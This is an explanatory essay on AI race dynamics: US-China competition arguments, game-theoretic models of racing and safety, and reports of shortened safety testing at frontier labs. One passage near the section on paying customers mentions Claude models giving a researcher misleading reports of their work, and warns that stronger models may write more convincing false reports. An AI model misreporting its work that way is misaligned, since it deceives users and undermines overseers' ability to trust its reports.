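Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that competition with China justifies moving fast in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". Large numbers of AI systems could do most work, including research on weapons, so whoever had them first might soon be able to overpower everyone else. An authoritarian government in that position could make its rule permanent and extend it abroad.

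Aschenbrenner also thinks that a big American lead would make AI safer, because the United States could give up part of its lead to pause and work on alignment at the most dangerous moment. He called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power stations. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests in chips, data centres and energy companies, and it now manages over $1.5 billion.

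In October 2024, Amodei proposed a related strategy that he called an "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale quickly and keep chips away from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and it would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it, until even its adversaries were better off giving up the competition.

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters," he added, according to Axios.

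### The prisoner's dilemma

Bessent's reasoning resembles the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses these payoffs to represent the case for racing, with the American payoff first in each pair and the Chinese payoff second.

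| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by racing whatever China does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject these payoffs and lower the value of a two-sided race from 2 to 1, because both countries would share its dangers. People might lose control of AI, someone might misuse it to seize power, or one country might attack the other to stop it from finishing first. Even a complete technical solution to alignment would not prevent the misuse or the war.

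They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would dominate. To dominate, a country might need AI many generations ahead of its rival's, and a losing rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres. They think AI companies can't currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model. If so, China may end up with part of what American companies gain by hurrying.

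With these changes, the United States does equally well by racing or holding back if China holds back. But if China races, the United States still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So if the chance that China races is fixed and above zero, racing remains the better choice, and the lower payoffs are not enough to answer Bessent's argument.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's third and more important objection is that racing makes a rival more likely to race, because it persuades the rival that holding back is dangerous. In the standard game, neither player's choice affects the other's. Suppose China will certainly race if the United States does, and will race with probability *q* if the United States holds back. Holding back is then worth 3(1 − *q*) to the United States. With the revised payoffs, racing is worth 1, so holding back is better if *q* is below two-thirds. With the original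 payoffs, racing is worth 2, so *q* has to be below one-third.

American restraint can therefore make sense even with the payoffs that favour racing, if it influences China enough. The thresholds are only illustrations, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose the numbers to show how the outcomes rank. The two authors also take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, and Bessent speaks as if this were already true of China.

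### Winning something nobody controls

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI safety researcher at MIT, calls the competition a "suicide race" in *The Hopium Wars*. He argues that because researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, both sides lose if either one builds it, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. If he is right, the 4 in the table should be one of the worst payoffs, and the United States gains nothing by building AGI before China.

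This argument is convincing only if loss of control is very likely. Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree that it could happen but expect developers to avoid it. Someone who is unsure has to compare two bad outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing lowers the chance of Chinese domination from 30 to 10 percent and raises the chance of losing control of AI from 10 to 20 percent. Racing is then worthwhile only if Chinese domination would be more than half as bad as losing control. Someone who thinks that losing control means extinction will probably decide against racing, unless they fear a permanent worldwide dictatorship almost as much.

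Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. If the first country to build it would dominate the others, the others have a strong reason to attack before it is finished. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore becomes more dangerous as his case for it becomes more convincing.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, draw on that paper but are less convinced that war is likely. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over a technology that many officials still regard as science fiction, though they think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. They also point out that Aschenbrenner never explained how the United States would get Beijing to accept its safety rules,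 and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator in the United States.

### Is China racing to AGI?

China's published plans don't read like plans for a race to AGI. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It mostly aims to spread AI through existing industries to help the economy and cope with demographic problems. The five-year plan from March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government also has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious national attempt at AGI would probably require.

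Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote him with approval, and the Transformer article is based on a paper he co-wrote, so these sources are not fully independent. Public documents also can't rule out a secret Chinese programme.

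Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer gives this little weight because these companies invest much less than American companies. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But DeepSeek has since raised nearly eight times Zhipu's total in a single round, partly from state-backed institutions. Its founder has also complained that it couldn't afford to train the largest models, which suggests that DeepSeek is limited more by a lack of money and chips than by a lack of ambition.

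There is good evidence that China is not running a crash programme for AGI, but much weaker evidence that Chinese companies would slow down if American ones did. They might speed up if they got more chips. However, Bessent has offered no evidence that the Chinese government would refuse a joint slowdown, and a government that wants AI mainly for economic growth may have less to lose from one than he assumes.

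### How big is the American lead?

In early December, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best released American models, though American companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

The lead in chips looks much larger. Bessent said in November that China's own chips were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The most advanced chip Chinese companies can buy with an American licence is the H200, which is not Nvidia's best. Bessent's government restricts these sales, so he has an interest in describing the gap as wide, but the Chinese companies' focus on cheap applications fits his account.

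A three-month lead leaves little time for the kind of slowdown Aschenbrenner proposes. If American companies stopped completely and Chinese companies kept up their present pace, the lead would be gone in three months. It would probably last somewhat longer, because Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models and would progress more slowly without new ones to copy. At half their present pace, they would need six months to catch up. Bessent therefore has a strong point that a long American pause would put the lead at risk if China didn't join it, but that doesn't mean American companies have to go as fast as they can.

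### Whose speed protects the lead?

The China argument depends on how far the best American developer is ahead of the best Chinese one. Much of what an American company does to compete doesn't change that lead. Suppose the American leader is three months ahead of China and a second American company is one month behind the leader. If the second company speeds up and gains a month, it catches up with the leader, but the United States is still only three months ahead of China. Only progress beyond that point adds to the national lead, and only if Chinese companies don't copy it. OpenAI and Anthropic have strong commercial reasons to overtake each other, but competition with China doesn't give them another reason to do so.

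The United States can also protect its lead by slowing China down. If export controls limited China to nine months' worth of progress a year, American companies could slow down by the same amount and keep the same lead. No company would want to slow down alone, because it would fall behind its American competitors, so they would need an agreement or a law.

Amodei recommends roughly this combination. He still insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he wants democratic governments and the industry to control the pace together, and he wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". His plan shows that someone can take the Chinese threat very seriously and still favour slower development at home. (Chip controls also restrain Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the plan suits his company.)

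Export controls also have drawbacks. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which each American restriction leads China to look for ways to put pressure on the United States, possibly over Taiwan, where manufacturers make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators say more restrictions will only make Chinese firms more self-sufficient. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips. If controls work now but encourage China to build an industry that no longer needs American chips, they will delay China only for a limited time, which is a reason to use that time to work on safety.

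The US government has not set its chip export policy as though everything depended on the race. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its export limits, including by allowing H200 sales. If Bessent is right that nothing else would matter once China pulled ahead, it is hard to see why the government lets China buy any chips that help it catch up.

Tegmark's alternative depends less on trust. To protect itself, each country would allow only AI tools that people can control, much as it already requires safety tests for medicines. The United States and China could coordinate their rules later. But a government that believed it could control AGI would still be tempted to go ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore want international agreements with ways to check compliance and penalties for cheating.

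### What the two governments have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026 and agreed to launch talks between their governments. The talks, planned for September, would be the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On 20 September, twelve days after he ruled out a pause, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries set up a system to warn each other about AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip export controls, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

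Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. EconoTimes reported in *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) that the governments were still developing the channel in mid-November and also planned to share methods for testing advanced models.

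Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). On the same trip, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

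None of these agreements limits how fast either country can train stronger models. They show that the two governments can agree on some AI risks while competing, but agreeing to report accidents is a much smaller concession than agreeing to slow down. Neither government has announced an offer to slow down if the other does, so nobody has tested Bessent's claim that China would refuse. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

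## Why would racing make an accident more likely?

The main objection to the companies' case for speed is that a race makes it more likely that somebody's AI will cause a disaster. OpenAI warned of this in its Charter, and Coxon repeated the warning when he said that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. The company gets the whole benefit of releasing sooner, but it would bear only part of the harm from an accident, because its rivals and the public would suffer too. Once one company shortens its tests, the others have a reason to shorten theirs, so they may all end up testing for one month even if they would all prefer six.

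Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of this process. The models show what has to be true for racing to be dangerous, but they can't predict how likely an accident is, because most of the numbers in them have to be assumed.

### A leader with a close rival

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

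A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Here *e* is the team's enmity, or how much it minds a rival winning. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, and one leads by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*. The leader therefore has to work out whether the follower would want to do that.

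- If the follower overtakes with a safety level just below *s* − *d*, its AI works with about that probability, so its expected payoff is almost *s* − *d*.
- If the follower lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the follower's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).

Overtaking pays when *s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. This is what happens with a lead of 0.2:

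| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff, whether or not it overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |

The leader wins in every row, but the threat of being overtaken is enough to make it give up precautions. At full enmity, the follower would drop every precaution rather than let the leader win, so the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows.

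A longer lead makes the leader safer, which supports Aschenbrenner's argument that the United States could use part of a big lead to work on alignment. But the leads between AI companies have been short, and short leads are more dangerous.

The formula also shows that the enmity that matters is the follower's. OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful rival that was about to succeed would have made OpenAI a follower with low enmity. Bessent's remark that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead is close to full enmity. In this model, such talk can raise the risk if it persuades the follower that losing would be unbearable, even if no one's technology changes. A leader could lower the risk by convincing the follower that it would share the benefits.

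### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the overall chance of disaster when each team's ability is random. The table below shows the results of their formulas for teams with full enmity. Ability varies over a range twice as wide as the safety scale, so a very able team can beat a weak one without dropping any precautions.

| What the teams know | Disaster with two teams | Disaster with five teams |
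|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's ability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes an accident more likely, mainly because the best two teams are likely to be closer in ability. When teams know each other's abilities, the average gap between the best two is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. Adding teams may not increase the danger when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

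Surprisingly, knowing how capable each team is can make an accident more likely. Two teams that know they are almost level can see that a small cut in precautions would decide the race. A team that knows nothing about anyone's ability can't tell whether a cut would change the result, so it has less reason to make one.

In a preliminary draft of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) found that this result depends on the team with the highest score always winning. If luck also matters, cutting safety a little only slightly improves a team's chance of winning. Teams that learn they are far apart in ability then compete less, and public knowledge of every team's ability is often safer than secrecy.

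This affects whether AI companies should reveal how strong their unreleased models are. The leading companies have overtaken one another several times in the past two years, which suggests that small advantages don't decide the race. Emery and colleagues therefore probably describe the current race better than the 2013 model does. Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to trust one another enough to agree on a slower pace, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge.

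The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous if the losers' AI can cause one too. Teams that are behind take fewer precautions, and every team is somewhat tempted to rely on the others to be careful. This version is more realistic, since every frontier company trains and releases powerful models.

### Why companies might race towards a bad outcome

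In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe. In their model, when more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

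Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed, and it becomes 10 percent faster. A firm with no rivals gains nothing, because it was already certain to win. If the firm is one of two equal firms, its chance rises from 50 percent to 52.4 percent, an improvement of about a twentieth. If it is one of ten, its chance rises from 10 percent to 10.9 percent, an improvement of about an eleventh. The more rivals a firm has, the more its chance improves in proportion, because its rivals account for more of the total speed.

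Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firms only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, the race is so dangerous that the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway.

Racing can be rational for each firm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 100 if AGI is safe, and that every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, the winner can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40, so AGI is worth building. Now suppose that competition from more firms raises the chance to 40 percent. The winner can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, and a firm that loses the race or stays out can expect −80. All the firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, but a firm that expects somebody to build it would still rather win. Dziuda told her university's public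 policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

A company in this position has good reason to race and also ask for rules that bind everyone, as Pachocki does. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models the same incentive, with each firm preferring to slow down only if its rivals do too. Executives who do both may therefore be sincere, although the model can't show that any particular one is.

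Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical market size. Extra money makes a crowded race more dangerous, but when there are few firms, they can spend it on safety as well as speed, and the risk may fall. A company's claim that it needs more capital to build AGI safely therefore depends on the race being fairly uncrowded.

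In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), Tan calls this range, in which players race for something with a negative expected value, the "suicide region". Tan's players are two states, and the loser gets almost nothing even if AGI is safe. Tan argues that a worse catastrophe doesn't deter them. If the harm from a catastrophe in the example above rises from 200 to 1,000, the winner expects −340 and the loser −400. Winning is still better by 60, because both would suffer the same harm and it cancels out. The argument holds only if a player expects that its rival would deploy equally dangerous AI even if the player held back. If both could wait, they would be comparing −340 with 0, and the size of the catastrophe would matter very much. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where companies can stop and start again, high risk rules out endless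 racing.

### How much slower would companies go together?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure the gap between racing and cooperating. In the paper's scenario, three companies start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its compute between customers, safety research and research that makes models stronger. A catastrophe at any one company would destroy all future profits for all three.

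When the three companies race, they finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. When a rule holds them all to the same pace, set to maximise their combined payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 5.8 percent.

Each month of waiting gives safety researchers more time but delays profits. If the three companies decide together to wait another month, the delay lowers their expected payoff by only 0.25 percent. A company that waits alone loses 2.75 percent, because it also becomes less likely to win the main commercial prize. Its waiting makes all three companies safer, but it counts only its own third of that benefit. It will therefore wait only if the total benefit is at least three times its loss, or about 8.3 percent, which is 33 times what would persuade the companies to wait together.

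Gan also estimates how much of the extra danger comes from the contest for the prize and how much from companies ignoring the danger they create for one another. The two causes multiply each other, so each one's share depends on which Gan removes first. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent if nobody could win the prize by being early, and to 33 percent if the contest remained but each company fully counted the danger from its own research. The right-hand column shows the same calculation for a lower assumed risk.

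| | Higher-risk case | Lower-risk case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe when racing | 75% | 25% |
| Chance under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's share of the difference, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies are judgments by the AI Futures Project's forecasters, taken from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan assumes that the prize makes up half of the industry's value, that safety gets 5 percent of compute and that compute doubles every six months. Gan also assumes that racing companies use half their compute to make models stronger, and adjusts the strength of the contest until they do. The model therefore shows how much more slowly companies would go if they chose their pace together, given that they would otherwise race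 this fast, but it doesn't show that they would.

The common rule is also strict enough to nearly stop research, since the companies would use only 0.06 percent of their compute to make models stronger. They would finish in 69 months only because their compute keeps doubling, and by then they would have about 2,900 times as much as at the start. If the near-stop in research made them buy fewer chips, they would take longer. With a rule that could delay AGI-level research by at most a year, they would finish in 30 months with a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

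The benefit of waiting depends on safety researchers learning something useful in the meantime. Gan finds that if researchers learned nothing, even companies acting together would not slow down, because doing so would only mean spending longer with dangerous models. Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 but favours a slower pace now, and he relies on the same condition in both cases.

In this model, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, companies would use at least half their compute on stronger models even with no prize for being early. They would do this because they want their profits sooner and ignore part of the danger to others. Someone who thinks AI is only moderately dangerous therefore can't use the model to blame the race for most of the speed.

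Gan's model does match the others in finding that more competitors make a catastrophe more likely. Two racing companies would take about 28 months, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while four or five would take under 15 months, with an 81 percent chance. Gan keeps the total danger at any given pace constant as companies join, so the increase comes entirely from their stronger incentive to hurry. The agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because they all rest on similar assumptions.

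### Does the winner take most?

Companies have a reason to take large risks for speed only if arriving first brings a large reward. In Tan's model, a player gains nothing from leading if the follower can expect half of AGI's value. In Gan's model, a company a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's chance of winning the prize. If being early mattered half as much, the racing companies would take 29 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent. If it mattered twice as much, they would take less than 15 months, and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 81 percent.

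AI companies have so far held only short leads over one another, which suggests that being early matters only moderately. If the same is true of AGI, the danger is smaller than the winner-takes-all models predict.

But companies act on what they expect to win. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that it hardly matters whether AGI would let one company decide humanity's future, as long as the companies' leaders believe it would. Anthropic's 2023 forecast of a permanent lead looks wrong now, but it gave any company that believed it a strong reason to hurry. The prospect of recursive self-improvement could revive that belief.

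Gan also considers what would happen if every company published its research findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear, and each company would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. Companies that release open-weight models today still gain a head start, because they usually publish a finished model after a delay and keep some of their methods private. Publishing everything would also help foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out, and could give criminals dangerous capabilities.

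### Do companies know how dangerous it is?

The teams in the 2013 model know exactly how much risk they add by dropping a precaution, but real companies don't. People within the same company disagree widely about the danger, as Hubinger and Amodei do at Anthropic. If companies also disagree, the one that most underestimates the danger will have the least reason to slow down, and the others will feel they have to keep up.

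Companies may also misjudge one another. Tan shows that a player who thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's places an extra value on winning, equal to the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference in safety. Such a player therefore races harder the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be. Suppose a company thinks it has a 70 percent chance of building AGI safely and its rival has a 60 percent chance. If a catastrophe would do 200 units of harm, winning is worth an extra 20 units to the company. If a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, winning is worth an extra 100.

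Companies don't necessarily share what they learn about dangers, either. A company that warns others about a dangerous new method also reveals that the method works. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), companies withhold true warnings more often when they have a valuable lead that others could still overtake, because they have more to lose if a rival speeds up. The companies that know most about a new danger may therefore be the least willing to report it.

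Better information might not help as much as these models imply. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely, advance one and a half steps and earn a higher immediate reward. Unsafe choices raised the risk of a setback if the player won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

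The researchers expected players to be more careful when the risk could reach 90 percent than when it could reach 60 percent, but found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. The researchers also looked for other patterns in the decisions of 338 players, and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it.

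Each player's choices put only that player at risk, so disregard for harm to others can't explain the large risks they took. They apparently took them because of what their opponents did. However, the researchers hadn't planned the analysis that produced this finding, and a player in an experiment has far less to lose than an AI company. The finding is weak evidence on its own, but it is a reason to look for the same pattern in companies' behaviour.

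### What changes when customers pay for safety

All these arguments assume that safety slows a company down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the 2013 model, says explicitly that safety standards are costly, so a company that follows them develops AI more slowly. But customers don't want a model that deletes their files or gives them false legal advice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on quality, and predicts that fierce competition will reduce many kinds of accident.

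Suppose the 2013 model is changed so that customers reward safety, and each unit of safety lowers a team's score by only *k* units instead of one. The follower now has to cut its safety by *d*/*k* to overtake, and the same steps as before give the leader a safety level of *d*/(*k* × *e*). With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, if customers offset three-quarters of the reduction in score, *k* is 0.25 and the leader's safety level rises from 0.2 to 0.8. If they offset all of it, no team gains by dropping precautions, and the number of teams and the enmity between them no longer matter.

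Tsoy (2026) models such a market more fully in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One AI company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives bad advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Each agency pays for extra safety training partly to gain an advantage over the others, so they generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

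This result is reassuring about competition between businesses that use AI, but less so about frontier companies. In this model, the frontier company supplies the AI and has no competitors. It may spend too little on safety, because it has to bargain over its fees and receives only part of the value that its safety work creates for the businesses. Stronger competition between the businesses can also reduce their profits and give them less reason to invest. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks.

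Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe than for accuracy. A travel agency that buys a more accurate chatbot gets most of the benefit itself, but if it pays extra for a model that is less likely to escape human control, nearly all the benefit goes to everyone else. The agency also remains exposed to every other company's models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar point about harms that are spread out, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

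Paying customers therefore undermine some of the conclusions about racing and leave others standing:

- For faults that customers notice and can avoid by switching, the prediction that more competitors mean less safety no longer follows from the 2013 model. It fails for the same reason in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, since money spent on this kind of safety also helps a firm to win.
- For a catastrophe that would hit everyone, the prediction survives. So does Tan's argument that its cost cancels out, because no customer can pay to be exempt.
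- Gan's gap between racing and a common rule survives even if companies spend much more on safety. When Gan raises safety research from 5 to 25 percent of every company's compute, racing companies also put more into making models stronger. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 4.1 percent if the companies also follow a common rule on speed.

Some safety work belongs in both groups. For example, the misleading reports that Redwood's researcher got from Claude models annoy paying customers, and the same fault would make a more powerful model dangerous. Customers will push companies to fix the fault when they catch a false report, but they can't do so when the report is convincing enough to fool them. Stronger models may become better at writing convincing false reports.

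## What has competition done to testing, releases and safety rules?

If racing makes companies careless, it should affect how long they test models, when they publish the results and what they promise to do about dangerous models. Journalists, former employees and outside reviewers have documented changes in all three since 2024. Only a few of these changes can be traced to a particular rival's actions, but several companies now mention rivals in their written safety rules.

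### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, on 13 May 2024. The Washington Post reported that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release, and that the safety team had to fit its tests into about a week. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* repeats one insider's comment, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

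According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which began the day after the launch, and some safety staff worked 20-hour days to finish in time. The Journal also reported that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. In its safety report, OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness as "medium", which was within its rules, but it did not publish the report until August.

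The accounts of the rushed tests come from anonymous sources, but this is still the clearest case of a company shortening its tests because of a rival's plans. The sources name both the rival and the date OpenAI wanted to beat.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the tests, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compares this with GPT-4, which testers had for six months before its release in 2023. Some testers now had less than a week. One of them called this "reckless" and thought OpenAI should have been getting more careful as its models improved.

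City AM reports that OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, and TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) also names DeepSeek. Nobody has shown that a specific rival release shortened a specific test, so this is evidence of general pressure.

The Financial Times also questioned what OpenAI was testing. A criminal might train a model further on specialised material, such as biology papers, to bring out dangerous abilities. OpenAI had said it would test for this, but had reportedly done so only with older, weaker models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave such a result only for GPT-4o. A former employee also criticised OpenAI for testing unfinished versions of a model and then releasing a later version.

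OpenAI answered that the unfinished versions were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. Four days after the Financial Times article, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company no longer always needed a long new training run to improve a model, so it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up. OpenAI would run automated tests on every major new model and use experts for occasional "deep dives", partly to check that the automated tests measured the right things.

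Later versions of a model may also need less testing. Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first public release, but repeats the assessment only if a later version is meaningfully more capable. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the maximum gap between its full assessments from three months to six because its teams were repeating tests instead of improving their methods.

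Companies have good reasons to spend less time on routine checks, but automation can't speed up every test. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Those tests can no longer show that a model is safe, but passing them doesn't prove that it is dangerous. An experiment in a real laboratory would reveal more, but it takes so long that stronger models are available before it ends. If the experiment takes six months and the company releases a new model every two months, the results will describe a model that is three generations old.

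The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that none of the nine companies it reviewed had run a trial on its flagship model to measure how much the model helps people carry out a dangerous task. A company that releases models quickly has to rely on quick tests instead, however well it automates them.

### Late safety reports

Developers usually release a new model with a model card or system card that describes how they tested the model and what they found. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a card and published a short one about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental, although it had opened the model to the public within days of that release. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promises it had made at the Seoul summit, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

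xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published no safety results for about six weeks. Samuel Marks, the Anthropic researcher, called this "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Marks worked for a competitor, but anyone could see that the document was missing.

Nobody has shown that a rival's move caused either delay. When a document is late, millions of people may use a model before outsiders can judge whether its tests were any good, though the lateness doesn't prove that the company skipped them.

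By 2026, a growing share of the use of new models took place inside the companies, before public release. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI disclosed that outside experts finished testing one of its models only after a period of broad internal use. No other company in the institute's review had said how its outside tests related to internal use, so others may do the same without disclosing it. A model that employees use to write code and run experiments can do harm before its release, but it also helps the company stay ahead. Waiting for outside testers before using it internally would slow research as well as sales.

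### When Anthropic waited

In mid-February 2025 Anthropic was days away from releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet and closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. Senior safety staff then warned Amodei that the model might help someone make a biological weapon. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the testers offered to work through the night and finish testing in 72 hours, which would have kept the release on schedule. Amodei told them they would do a bad job that way. They took almost a week and concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

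This account comes largely from Amodei, and the delay was short. The episode shows that a company can delay a release because of a test result even while it is raising money. But Amodei called even a few days' delay "painful" because of the competition, so a laboratory experiment lasting several months would be very hard to justify to investors.

Anthropic made a larger sacrifice in 2026 when it restricted access to its Mythos model. Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in software, including in nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks on them for as little as $50 a run. In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security.

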